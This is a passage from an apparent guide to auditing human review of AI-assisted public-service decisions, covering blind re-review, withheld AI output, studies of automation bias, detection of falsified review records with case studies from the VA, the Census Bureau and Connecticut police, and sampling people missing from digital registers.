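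Planting test cases in an emergency service could be dangerous. If police received a fictitious report from a woman at extreme risk, they might send a patrol that a real woman needed. A separate training exercise is safer, but officers will know it is a test.

Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not when. The auditor should look for shared causes before blaming anyone. If all 12 caseworkers miss the same error, their screen may not show the document that reveals it.

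### Blind re-review

Planted cases test how well reviewers catch errors the auditor invented. To find out how often the AI makes real errors, the auditor can use blind re-review, in which a qualified person decides the same case again without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The agency has to remove the AI's score and summary from the case file, along with any of the first caseworker's notes that repeat them.

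The auditor should draw the sample from the AI's recommendations rather than from final refusals. When a caseworker overrides a recommended refusal, the applicant gets the benefit, so a sample of refusals would leave out every error that caseworkers caught.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 cases in which the AI recommended refusal, and the second reviewer would have granted 24 of them. Qualified people often disagree about medical evidence, so the 24 aren't necessarily all errors. A panel that doesn't know who reached which answer reads the 24 files and finds that the AI was wrong in 15. The AI's estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the second reviewer may have missed some errors.

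The auditor then checks what the first caseworker did with those 15 files. If the caseworker had overridden the AI in three of them, the estimated detection rate, d, is 20%, with an interval of about 7% to 45%. Real errors are usually too rare for a sample of this size to give a precise rate, so it is useful to add planted cases.

The auditor can have two people independently re-review the same sample of files. If they disagree with each other on 7% of files and with the original caseworker on 8%, most of the disagreement with the caseworker may come from difficult cases rather than careless approval.

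Auditors need a different definition of error for predictions. According to Martínez Cristóbal, the 2024 audit of RisCanvi found that the full assessment missed about 72% of prisoners at risk of violent reoffending. Validators couldn't have foreseen every later crime from the file. The second reviewer should therefore judge what the evidence supported on the day of the assessment, without knowing what the prisoner did afterwards.

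A blind re-review uses real people's files, so the auditor may discover that someone has wrongly lost a benefit. Before the audit starts, the agency should agree to reopen such cases promptly and pay any arrears. It should also limit who can read the files, since they may contain medical records.

### Withholding the AI's output

An auditor can measure how much the AI influences caseworkers by hiding its output in randomly chosen cases. The software still processes every file, but caseworkers decide the chosen cases without seeing the result. Because the selection is random, these cases should otherwise be similar to those where the output is shown.

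Suppose caseworkers reach the same answer as the AI in 380 of 400 cases (95%) when they can see its output, and in 320 of another 400 (80%) when they can't. Seeing the output moved decisions towards the AI's answer in about 15 cases per 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 20. Smaller effects need larger samples, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 90% to 95%, the auditor needs about 430 cases in each group.

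That influence may have been good or bad, since following the AI improves decisions if it is more accurate than the caseworkers. The auditor can use blind re-review to check whether caseworkers made more errors with the AI's output or without it, and especially what they did when the AI was wrong.

The comparison can be distorted if caseworkers take more care when they notice the output is missing, or if they find it elsewhere in the file. Staff who have relied on the AI for years may also have lost some skill, which would make their unaided decisions worse. The EDPS suggests periodically testing staff without the system's support, which would help reveal such a loss.

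The test shouldn't deprive anyone of a useful warning. If an AI system flags a woman as being at high risk of violence, the police need to see the flag. In a safer version, officials record a provisional decision before they see the AI's output. The auditor counts how often they then switch to the AI's answer, and how often they are right to switch. But recording a provisional decision may itself make officials more careful, so they may perform better in the test than in their everyday work.

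A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that a public service can randomly withhold an algorithm's recommendations. A judge received the algorithm's risk assessments of arrested people in only some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

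### Experiments on how people use AI advice

Researchers disagree about how readily officials defer to AI. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

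The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They didn't favour the algorithm over the expert either, and this time stereotypes had no detectable effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits.

These experiments didn't find automation bias, meaning extra trust in advice because it comes from a machine. But they don't show that officials check advice well, because people could defer too much to both the algorithm and the expert. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection regulator, describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. People had written all of it. Bad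 advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it had. A second reviewer who can see a colleague's answer may therefore be no more independent than one who can see the AI's.

Barot also describes an experiment in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Clinicians with and without the AI's recommendations performed about equally well overall, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't. An auditor who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this, which is a good reason to analyse the cases where the AI was wrong separately.

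People can also trust an algorithm too little. In forecasting experiments that Barot reviews, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human predictions over the algorithm's, even when the human predictions had up to twice as many errors.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, tested whether 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a biased AI. The participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They made hiring and lending decisions rather than decisions about public services, but a benefits caseworker who sees one file at a time would have similar difficulty spotting a pattern of bias.

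An auditor can't learn from experiments how a particular agency's staff behave, since most experiments use invented cases without the usual workload or consequences. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), which is about fraud detection in American federal agencies, argues that audits should examine how staff actually use AI outputs as well as whether the model is accurate.

### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

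In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green objects that all of them rely on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most research suggests they can't.

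He says the task is part of the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to judge when the algorithms are wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining the output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. When people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

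Green argues that promising human review that doesn't work makes a flawed system seem safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After a facial recognition error led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the technology companies had chosen to introduce the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers who used the match.

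Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, including evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until its problems are fixed.

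The evidence may be more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In the later Dane County trial, the judge did better than the algorithm. Green also accepts that better design, such as asking for a provisional decision first, might improve oversight, though he says how much is an open empirical question.

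Defenders of human review can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. A caseworker can listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form, and people can ask an identifiable official to explain the decision. Green agrees that individual circumstances matter, but points to experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised, often without realising it. A caseworker who sees a fraud score before meeting an applicant may give more weight to possible signs of fraud in what the applicant says.

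Planted cases and blind re-review can test whether human oversight works in one agency, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether it works in general. But Green's argument affects what the auditor should report. Suppose one agency's AI recommends 40,000 refusals a month and is wrong in 20% of them, and its caseworkers catch 75% of the errors. A second agency's AI recommends the same number but is wrong in 2%, and its caseworkers catch only 10% of the errors. The first agency's reviewers are much more careful, but it still wrongly refuses 2,000 people each month, compared with 720 at the second. The auditor should therefore publish the AI's error rate and the number of errors left after review, alongside the share that reviewers caught.

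## How can review records be falsified, and how is that detected?

An agency can inflate its reported review rate by altering its records. The fictional agency could raise its reported rate of timely reviews from 80% to 95% of registered refusals by changing the dates on 5,400 late entries.

A record is falsified when somebody knowingly makes an untrue entry, or knowingly changes or deletes a true one. Records can also be wrong by accident, and an auditor can often prove that a record is wrong without being able to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

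### Six ways a record can mislead

| What happened | Trace it leaves | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff entered a review after the fact | The system created the entry later than the review time it states | The caseworker reviewed a paper file during an outage and typed up the result later |
| Staff approved cases in bulk, and the system recorded separate reviews | Dozens of approvals in the same second, or at perfectly even intervals | The caseworker read the files earlier and released them together |
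| Several people used one login | The account is active on two computers at once, or while its owner is on leave | The owner forgot to log out of one computer |
| Staff copied the reasons or had software write them | Identical wording in unrelated cases, or wording that matches the AI's draft | The agency's lawyers require standard paragraphs |
| Somebody deleted cases | Gaps in the case numbers, or payments and notices without a case | Staff merged duplicates, or the retention period ended |
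| Staff worked carefully only while auditors were present | Reviews become longer and overrides more common when the audit begins, then both fall back | The agency brought in extra staff or finished a training course that month |

If reviewers work more carefully during an audit than they usually do, the records from that period are accurate but give a false picture of the rest of the year. Auditors can also miss cases when an agency relabels its decisions or can't find the files.

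### Comparing records

A caseworker who types a false entry into the review register usually can't alter the document store's log, the phone company's list of calls or the building's door records. The auditor should match these records to the register by account, case number and time, and look for reviews entered for files that nobody opened and for opened files with no review entry.

Before treating a difference between recorded times as suspicious, the auditor should check the clocks. If the register's clock is four minutes slow, a caseworker may appear to have approved a case before opening it. The auditor can find the error by comparing the times that both systems recorded for the same event, such as a login. A difference of exactly one hour often means that one system was not adjusted for summer time.

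Some recorded review times are impossible, whatever the clocks show. Suppose caseworker 7's account records 160 four-minute reviews in one day, with no overlaps. That is 640 minutes of reviewing, but her shift on the rota was only 450 minutes. Unless she worked overtime, some of the times are wrong or someone else used her account.

To find copied reasons, the auditor can remove names, dates and numbers and count how often the same wording recurs. Standard paragraphs will also produce many matches, so the auditor should then check whether each reason fits its file, since "Knee has improved since surgery" would be wrong for an applicant with asthma. The best way to check whether software wrote a reason is to compare it with the AI's stored draft. Timing also helps, because nobody can type 90 words in the four seconds between opening a file and saving the reason. The caseworker may have dictated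 or prepared the text elsewhere, so the auditor should ask.

Auditors can detect reviewing that improves only for an audit by comparing records from before, during and after it. Suppose the median review lasts 40 seconds in April, six minutes in May after the agency announces an audit, and 50 seconds in July after the auditors leave. Changes in the difficulty of cases could explain some of this. But if review times didn't change at a similar office that wasn't audited, the announcement is the more likely cause.

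Staff have less time to prepare if the auditor names the cases and copies their records on the same day, though staff may know that audits happen. This doesn't help if somebody falsified the records months earlier, so the auditor also needs logs from other systems.

Finally, the auditor can show the named reviewer an entry and ask whether she made it. She may reply that she was on holiday, that a supervisor used her login or that her manager told her to clear the queue. The auditor should interview her without her manager present, and should check her answer against leave and login records because she may deny making an entry to avoid blame for careless work.

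### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable. One common design is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every later fingerprint.

A simplified fingerprint can be worked out on a calculator by writing the last three digits of the case number and the review time as one number, adding the previous entry's fingerprint, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so zero is added instead.

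| Entry | Content | Number to divide by 997 | Fingerprint (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 306, reviewed at 10:26 | 3,061,026 + 0 | 236 |
| 2 | Case 307, reviewed at 16:41 | 3,071,641 + 236 | 120 |
| 3 | Case 308, reviewed at 16:55 | 3,081,655 + 120 | 48 |

The agency sent its notices at 16:00, so the reviews of cases 307 and 308 came too late. Suppose a manager changes the review time for case 307 from 16:41 to 15:41. The second calculation becomes 3,071,541 + 236, which leaves a remainder of 20 instead of 120. The third fingerprint then becomes 945 instead of 48. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the stored fingerprints no longer match the entries.

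A forger can easily construct a different entry with the same fingerprint under the toy function, because it has only 997 possible fingerprints. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77, and nobody has published a practical way to do the same with it.

But a manager who controls the whole log can falsify it without defeating the function. She can change the time, recalculate the later fingerprints and store 20 and 945 in place of 120 and 48. The new chain is consistent. She could also delete the third entry, leaving a valid chain of two.

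To detect either change, someone outside the agency has to hold a checkpoint, a note of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries at a known time. If an audit office recorded "three entries, fingerprint 48" at 17:00, neither altered chain will match. A checkpoint shows that something changed, but not what the original entry contained. To see the original, the outsider needs a full copy of the entries, which may include personal data and so needs more protection.

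Checkpoints should be frequent, because the agency can still rewrite anything it has added since the last one. A checkpoint just before notices go out is especially useful. In the example, a checkpoint at 16:00 would cover only one entry. If the log later listed a second review at 15:41, the auditor would know that somebody had added it after 16:00.

Such a log shows that an entry has not changed since the first outside checkpoint that covers it, but not that the entry was true. If a caseworker clicks "reviewed" without opening the file, the chain preserves the false entry. A program that marks every case as reviewed at 15:30 would also produce a valid chain.

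### The veterans' waiting lists

Auditors have also tested records of human work against independent evidence in cases that didn't involve AI. In 2014, inspectors found false waiting times at hospitals run by the Veterans Health Administration, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The hospitals aimed to see patients within 14 days of the date the patient wanted, which a clerk entered as the "desired date".

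For example, a veteran might ask on 3 March for the earliest possible appointment and get one on 10 June. If the clerk entered 10 June as the desired date, the computer recorded a wait of zero days instead of 99.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes interviews with 79 employees who helped schedule appointments in Phoenix, Arizona. Thirty said they had entered wrong desired dates, which produced false zero-day waits. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

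The inspectors also recalculated the waits for a sample of 226 first appointments in primary care. The official data gave an average of 24 days, but the inspectors found an average of 115, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (May 2014). At least a quarter of these veterans had received some other care at Phoenix, for instance in the emergency room, but the official figure still greatly understated the average wait for primary care.

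Other veterans had no recorded wait. In April 2014, about 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list, but the inspectors found 1,700 more who were waiting and weren't on it. They found about 1,100 of these through a report of newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment, 400 through saved images of helpline requests, and 200 through referrals by other clinics. By August, the inspectors had found over 3,500 veterans missing from the list.

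Staff had destroyed earlier paper printouts of helpline requests after dealing with them, so the inspectors could not confirm that those callers got appointments. The inspectors visited other VA facilities without notice to reduce the risk that staff would destroy evidence, manipulate data or rehearse their answers. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017) also used 365 boxes of documents from "preservation bins" in its criminal investigation at Phoenix.

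An auditor of AI-assisted decisions should find out which dates staff can type or change. Suppose an agency promises a human review within five days of a case entering the review queue. Staff could meet that promise by keeping cases in a folder and adding them to the queue only when someone had time to review them. The auditor would find those cases by comparing the AI's run logs with the queue, just as the inspectors compared requests for appointments with the waiting list.

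### Repeat interviews at the US Census Bureau

US Census Bureau interviewers question households for surveys such as the Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly unemployment rate. An interviewer can save hours by making up the answers at home, so the Bureau has long had to look for fabricated interviews.

The Census Bureau checks for falsified interviews by contacting some of the households again. A second interviewer checks whether the first one reached the right address, who lives there and whether some of the recorded answers were correct. In *Interviewer Falsification in Census Bureau Surveys* (1988), Schreiner, Pennie and Newbrough studied confirmed cases at the bureau. They found that most involved entirely invented interviews, and that newer interviewers were more likely to falsify.

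Repeat interviews are good at catching interviewers who invent many of their interviews. If an interviewer invents ten of her 50 interviews and the bureau repeats eight at random, it has about an 86% chance of repeating at least one invented interview. If she invents only one, the chance is 16%.

A household may not remember an interview because someone else in the home answered or the interviewer went to the wrong flat. The bureau therefore has to follow up a mismatch before it accuses anyone of fraud.

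Repeat contact carries over only partly, because a household knows whether it was interviewed, but an applicant for a benefit usually can't tell whether a caseworker opened her file. When records mention conversations, such as calls to applicants or their doctors, the auditor can phone a random selection of those people and ask whether the conversation took place and what it was about. When a review consisted only of reading, the auditor has to rely on system logs and the reviewer. Blind re-review can show whether the decision was right, but it can't establish whether anyone read the file the first time.

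### Connecticut's traffic tickets

Mismatched records led to accusations against the Connecticut State Police. State law requires officers to record the race and other characteristics of drivers they stop, so that researchers can look for racial profiling. In 2018, police leaders found that four troopers had recorded hundreds of tickets they never issued in order to appear more productive.

After journalists revealed this, a research group called the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project audited the records of 1,301 officers. It compared more than 800,000 infractions reported to the profiling database between 2014 and 2021 with the court system's ticket records. According to the news site CT Mirror, the group could not corroborate 25,966 of the reported infractions and said the number of falsified records might exceed 58,000. The group singled out 130 officers with the most significant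 discrepancies.

The audit compared the profiling database with court records to find infractions that appeared in only one of them. Those found only in the profiling database were more likely to involve white drivers, while those found only in the court records were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Both kinds of error could hide racial profiling, whether or not anyone intended that.

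Connecticut's governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out whether officers had deliberately falsified traffic stop records. Her team reported in early 2024 that 74 of the 81 officers still serving were unlikely to have committed intentional misconduct, and that seven might have. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) adds that 32 of the 49 retired officers were unlikely to have knowingly falsified records, and that the team could make no finding on 14. In total, the team considered deliberate falsification unlikely for 106 of the 130 officers, or about 82%.

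The team attributed most discrepancies to carelessness, poor training, dispatchers' errors and faulty equipment. Some officers had filed profiling data for parking tickets. One trooper had deliberately entered verbal warnings as infractions to boost his figures. He recorded false results for real stops, much as a caseworker might record a full review after only glancing at a file.

Daly's investigation also had limits. It relied on the police's own work to reconcile the records, and retired officers didn't have to cooperate. It did not examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the profiling database. The ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group, wrote in *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) that reading Daly's report closely had reinforced its concerns.

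The police department later referred nine more officers for investigation after an internal review, according to the Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*. Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024) reported in April that the troopers faced no state charges. Connecticut Public's *Feds close investigation into CT state police ticketing scandal* (2024) reported in August that the federal investigation had also ended without charges. Neither outcome proves that the records were honest, because a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than an audit finding.

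Part of the dispute was over the word "falsified". The audit applied it to any record that did not reflect a real stop, but many people take it to mean a deliberate lie. Ken Barone, who co-wrote the audit, said it never sought to establish intent. An auditor who finds review entries without matching document logs should call them "unmatched" until there is evidence of what the reviewer knew.

The auditor should let the agency explain the unmatched entries before publication, then test its explanations. For example, if managers blame a network failure, the mismatches should cluster on the days it occurred, and if they blame paper files, the auditor should be able to find those files. Someone independent of the agency should check at least a random sample of these explanations.

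### When a published review rate invites falsification

The false records in Phoenix and Connecticut made performance look better. Reported waiting times at Phoenix were one factor in awards and pay rises for its leaders. The VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts after the interim report. An agency that publishes a review rate, or promises that people review every decision, can create the same pressure.

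*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines this problem in English health care. In the early 2000s, the government rated health organisations from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met targets, and managers of failing organisations could lose their jobs. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. At some services, the number of recorded responses dropped sharply just after eight minutes.

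An auditor of human review can look for a similar jump in review times. If an agency requires at least four minutes per file, and the log shows hundreds of reviews lasting just over four minutes but hardly any lasting three or five, staff may be leaving files open until the time is up. The jump could also occur because the software blocks approval before four minutes, so the auditor should check whether it does.

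Bevan and Hood allowed that targets may sometimes work. Reported waiting times in England fell dramatically, but weak auditing made it hard to know how much of the improvement was genuine. They also distinguished people by how they respond to targets. Some admit their failures voluntarily, some don't advertise failures but won't manipulate the data, and "reactive gamers" broadly share the organisation's goals but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity.

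People have a reason to falsify review records if their pay or jobs depend on the published review rate, and an opportunity if they enter the data themselves and nobody checks it. They are most tempted when they can't reach the target honestly. The fictional agency promises to review all 40,000 refusals a month, but its 12 caseworkers have time to review at most about 54% of them. If a manager demands 100% without hiring anyone, the caseworkers will either review carelessly or make false entries.

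Bevan and Hood recommend better auditing and making it harder for managers to predict how others will assess them. An agency could announce that checks of human review will happen throughout the year without disclosing the dates, offices or cases. It could publish the auditor's estimate beside its own rate, and give no bonus for reaching a particular percentage. It should also let caseworkers record "not reviewed: no time" without penalty, so that those who are overloaded aren't pushed to falsify the record.

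## Who is missing when the sample comes from digital records?

An agency can keep honest records that still leave people out. The people most likely to be missing are digitally excluded users, who can't use an online service or can use it only with help. Many of them deal with the agency through an assisted channel, such as the telephone, a paper form, an office counter or a relative who applies for them. An auditor who samples only from the online register will miss some of these people and mistake others for ordinary online users.

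### How people drop out

A woman applying for a disability benefit might start the online form at a library, be unable to upload her medical certificate, and have the session time out. The agency would have no case number for her, and its AI would never score her. Her attempt doesn't belong in the review rate, because there was no decision to review, unless the system later closes it as a failed application. The auditor should still report how many people start the form without finishing it. The website's logs may show this, but the count may include people who stopped because they realised they don't qualify and people who finished on a second attempt.

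Suppose she sends a paper form instead. The agency refuses her on 28 March, and a clerk types the case into the register on 9 April. An auditor who copied the register on 31 March won't have her case. If the clerk dates the refusal 28 March, April's sample won't include it either. The auditor can find such cases by copying the register again some weeks later and checking for newly added refusals from March. The auditor can also compare the typed version with the paper documents. If the clerk reduced a three-page doctor's letter to "knee pain", a caseworker who saw only those words never considered the medical evidence.

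Or her nephew might apply for her from his own account. The register then shows an ordinary online application, so an auditor who samples assisted cases separately will put her in the wrong group. The refusal goes to his inbox, and a survey sent to the address on file will also reach him. The UK government's progress report *Digital Inclusion Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) acknowledges that many people manage by sharing passwords or staying logged in on shared devices. An agency could make these cases easier to find by asking on the form whether somebody helped.

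Some paper files never reach the register. Auditors will find many of them by comparing the register with notices and payments, as in the completeness test, but this comparison will miss a form that a local office rejected at the counter without opening a case.

Some people never learn that the agency refused them, because the letter went to an old address or the notice is in an online account they can't open. Their cases may be on the register, but they won't appeal, complain or answer a survey about refusals.

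### How many people are offline?

In Britain, 1.6 million people have no internet connection, according to the UK government's progress report. Figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported by the trade news site ISPreview (2026), show that 6% of adults have no internet at home. Of these, 83% are 65 or older, and 42% have asked someone else to do something online for them. Among adults who are online, 20% have only a smartphone, which can make a long form with attachments hard to complete.

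Internet use varies widely within the European Union. *Digital economy and society statistics*, from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, shows that around 10% of people in Croatia, Portugal and Greece had never used the internet in 2025, compared with less than 1% in Denmark. Eurostat's *E-government services used by 72% of people in the EU* (2026) shows that 98.0% of Danes aged 16 to 74 used a public authority's website or app in 2025, but only 57.7% of Italians and 24.1% of Romanians did. Some of those who didn't may have had no reason to contact an authority.

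People can be online and still be unable to manage a benefit application. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 93% of people in the EU used the internet at least weekly in 2025, but that 40% lacked basic digital skills.

National averages probably understate how many benefit applicants are offline. The UK government notes that people who are offline are often disabled, older or on lower incomes, as are many benefit applicants. Eurostat's figures on public authority websites leave out everyone over 74, an age group that makes up about two-thirds of British adults without home internet. An auditor should therefore look for figures on the people a service is meant for, rather than the whole population.

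### What the missing cases do to the review rate

Suppose the fictional agency hires more caseworkers, and people now review 98% of the 36,000 registered refusals in time. They review only 60% of the 4,000 refusals that aren't on the register. That makes 35,280 reviews on the register and 2,400 off it:

(35,280 + 2,400) / 40,000 = 94.2%

An auditor who sampled only the register would report that about 98% of people got a review. That is only a few percentage points above the true rate, but the sample would exclude 1,600 of the 2,320 people who got no review. People outside the register have a 40% risk of getting no review, compared with 2% for everyone else.

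If the auditor knows nothing about how the agency handled the 4,000 missing refusals, they can again only say that the overall review rate lies between 88.2% (35,280 / 40,000), if nobody reviewed any of them, and 98.2% (39,280 / 40,000), if somebody reviewed them all. In general, if r is the review rate on the register and m is the share of refusals missing from it, the overall rate lies between (1 − m)r and (1 − m)r + m. These limits differ by m, which is ten percentage points here.

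A larger sample from the register gives a better estimate of r but leaves m unchanged.

| Registered refusals checked | Review rate on the register, with 95% confidence | Possible rate for all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 299, of which 293 had a review | 95.7% to 99.1% | 86.1% to 99.2% |
| 3,000, of which 2,940 had a review | 97.4% to 98.4% | 87.7% to 98.6% |
| All 36,000 | 98% | 88.2% to 98.2% |

Reading all 36,000 registered files still leaves the overall review rate uncertain by ten percentage points, because the missing files remain unchecked. A much smaller sample that includes some of the missing files gives a narrower range. If the auditor checks 299 registered refusals and a random 100 of the missing ones, and finds reviews in 293 of the first group and 60 of the second, the overall rate is between about 92% and 96%, with 95% confidence.

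An auditor who can't get the missing files could narrow the range by assuming, for instance, that the agency reviews unregistered refusals no more often than registered ones. That would lower the upper limit from 98.2% to 98%, but the lower limit, which matters more to the people affected, would stay at 88.2%.

### Sampling each assisted channel

If the agency can identify its assisted cases, the auditor should take a separate sample from each channel. Sampling 59 refusals each from telephone, paper, counter and helper applications (236 in total) would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing review in any channel where 5% of refusals had no review. A single random sample of 299 from all 40,000 refusals would include only about 30 unregistered ones, too few for the auditor to conclude much about them.

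Most of the work is finding and reading paper files, which may mean visiting several offices. The main source of error is wrong labels, like the nephew's "online" application. The auditor can look for phone numbers or email addresses that appear on several applications and ask those applicants whether they had help. A shared number can also indicate fraud, so the auditor should make clear that the question isn't an accusation.

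### Postal and doorstep surveys

The auditor has to look outside the agency to find people with no file at all. Ofcom, for example, sends interviewers door to door for its survey of technology use. Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2026* (2026) describes 4,033 doorstep interviews in 400 small areas between March and June 2026. About a fifth of the 2025 sample had answered online, but Ofcom went back to doorstep interviews alone, partly because they represent offline people best.

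The interviews alone would have taken about 1,700 hours and the vouchers would have cost about £20,000, not counting travel or visits where no one answered. A general survey of this size would still find few of the people an auditor needs. If the agency had refused 1% of adults in the past year, about 40 of the 4,033 people surveyed would have been refused. If one in ten refusals was missing from the register, the survey would find about four of the missing cases. Auditors would do better to knock on doors in areas where many people are likely to need the benefit, though the result would then apply only to those areas.

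Postal surveys are cheaper, but they miss people who have moved or who find forms difficult, and those may be the same people who couldn't complete the application. In Ofcom's mixed survey of 2025, only 19 interviews came by post. Ofcom's *Barriers to Household Connectivity* found that 56% of people who don't use the internet have a landline, so a telephone survey that called only landlines would miss the other 44%. None of these methods works well for people without a fixed home.

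Respondents may also remember an unfinished form as a refusal, or confuse one benefit with another. The auditor should therefore ask to see the decision letter and ask permission to look up the case.

### Sampling through advice centres

Advice centres, food banks and legal clinics already know people who have had trouble with the agency. The auditor might ask 20 centres for the ten most recent refusals each has seen from the audit month, because staff may otherwise pick the most shocking. This costs far less than a doorstep survey, but it takes up advisers' time, and each client has to agree to share confidential information.

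The auditor can use cases from advice centres to find failures but not to estimate how common failures are, because the cases aren't chosen at random. People go to an advice centre when something has gone wrong, and many others don't know the centre exists.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Advice centres can also help the auditor estimate how many refusals are missing altogether. Suppose the centres know of 200 different refusals from the month, and the auditor finds 180 of them on the register. If those 200 are typical of all refusals, the register contains 90% of the total:

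36,000 × 200 / 180 = 40,000

So about 4,000 refusals are missing from the register, including some that may be on neither list. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

The estimate is rough because it relies on only 200 cases from the centres. The 95% confidence interval for the share on the register is about 85% to 93%, which gives a total of roughly 38,500 to 42,300. The number missing could therefore range from about 2,500 to 6,300.

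The method relies on people who seek advice being as likely as anyone else to be on the register. The next table keeps the true total at 40,000 and varies who goes to the centres.

| Who goes to the advice centres | Found on the register, out of 200 | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix of refused applicants | 180 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Many people whom advisers had helped to apply online | 190 | 37,900 | 1,900 |
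| Many people whose paper forms the agency had mislaid | 150 | 48,000 | 12,000 |

In the second row, the estimate leaves out more than half of the missing refusals, and in the third it is three times their true number. The auditor can't tell from the two lists which row is right, but can get some idea by asking the centres how their clients applied and when they first came for help. A third list, perhaps from food banks, also helps. If the estimates from different pairs of lists disagree by more than chance would explain, the assumption fails for at least one pair. Even if they agree, all the lists may still be missing the same people, such as those who are housebound.

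Matching errors also have a large effect. If a clerk misspelled nine of the 180 names and the auditor fails to match them, 171 matches remain. The estimated total then rises to about 42,100, and the estimated number missing goes up by half.

The estimate gives the number of missing refusals but not how many of them had a review. To estimate that, the auditor can trace the 20 refusals that weren't on the register. If 12 of them had a review, the rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

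### Why appeals and complaints mislead

To appeal a refusal, a person has to learn of it, understand it, meet the deadline and get through the procedure. Digitally excluded users are more likely to fail at each of these steps. Agencies sometimes cite a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound, but the number may also be low because these users could not appeal.

Suppose that 5% of people with registered refusals appeal, but only 0.5% of people with unregistered refusals do. That makes 1,800 appeals from the first group and 20 from the second. Unregistered refusals are 10% of all refusals but only about 1% of appeals. If the people who appeal are otherwise typical of their group, 36 of the 1,800 and eight of the 20 had no review. An auditor who sampled appeals would estimate that 2.4% of refusals went unreviewed, when the true figure is 5.8%.

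A sample of appealed cases can also look worse than average, because people may appeal mostly when the agency has handled their case badly. Complaints can double after a newspaper article even if nothing has changed at the agency. A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the first review was careless, since the applicant may have sent new evidence.

Asking people whether a person reviewed their case doesn't help much, because they usually can't know. The decision letter may look the same whether a caseworker spent ten minutes on the file or none. Someone who talked to a clerk at the counter may believe the clerk decided the case, when the clerk only typed in the form. Another may blame a computer for a refusal that a caseworker considered carefully.

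A survey should ask people only about what they can know, such as how they applied, who helped them, what evidence they sent, when the letter came, and whether anyone contacted them about it. The auditor can then look for the human review in the agency's records.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

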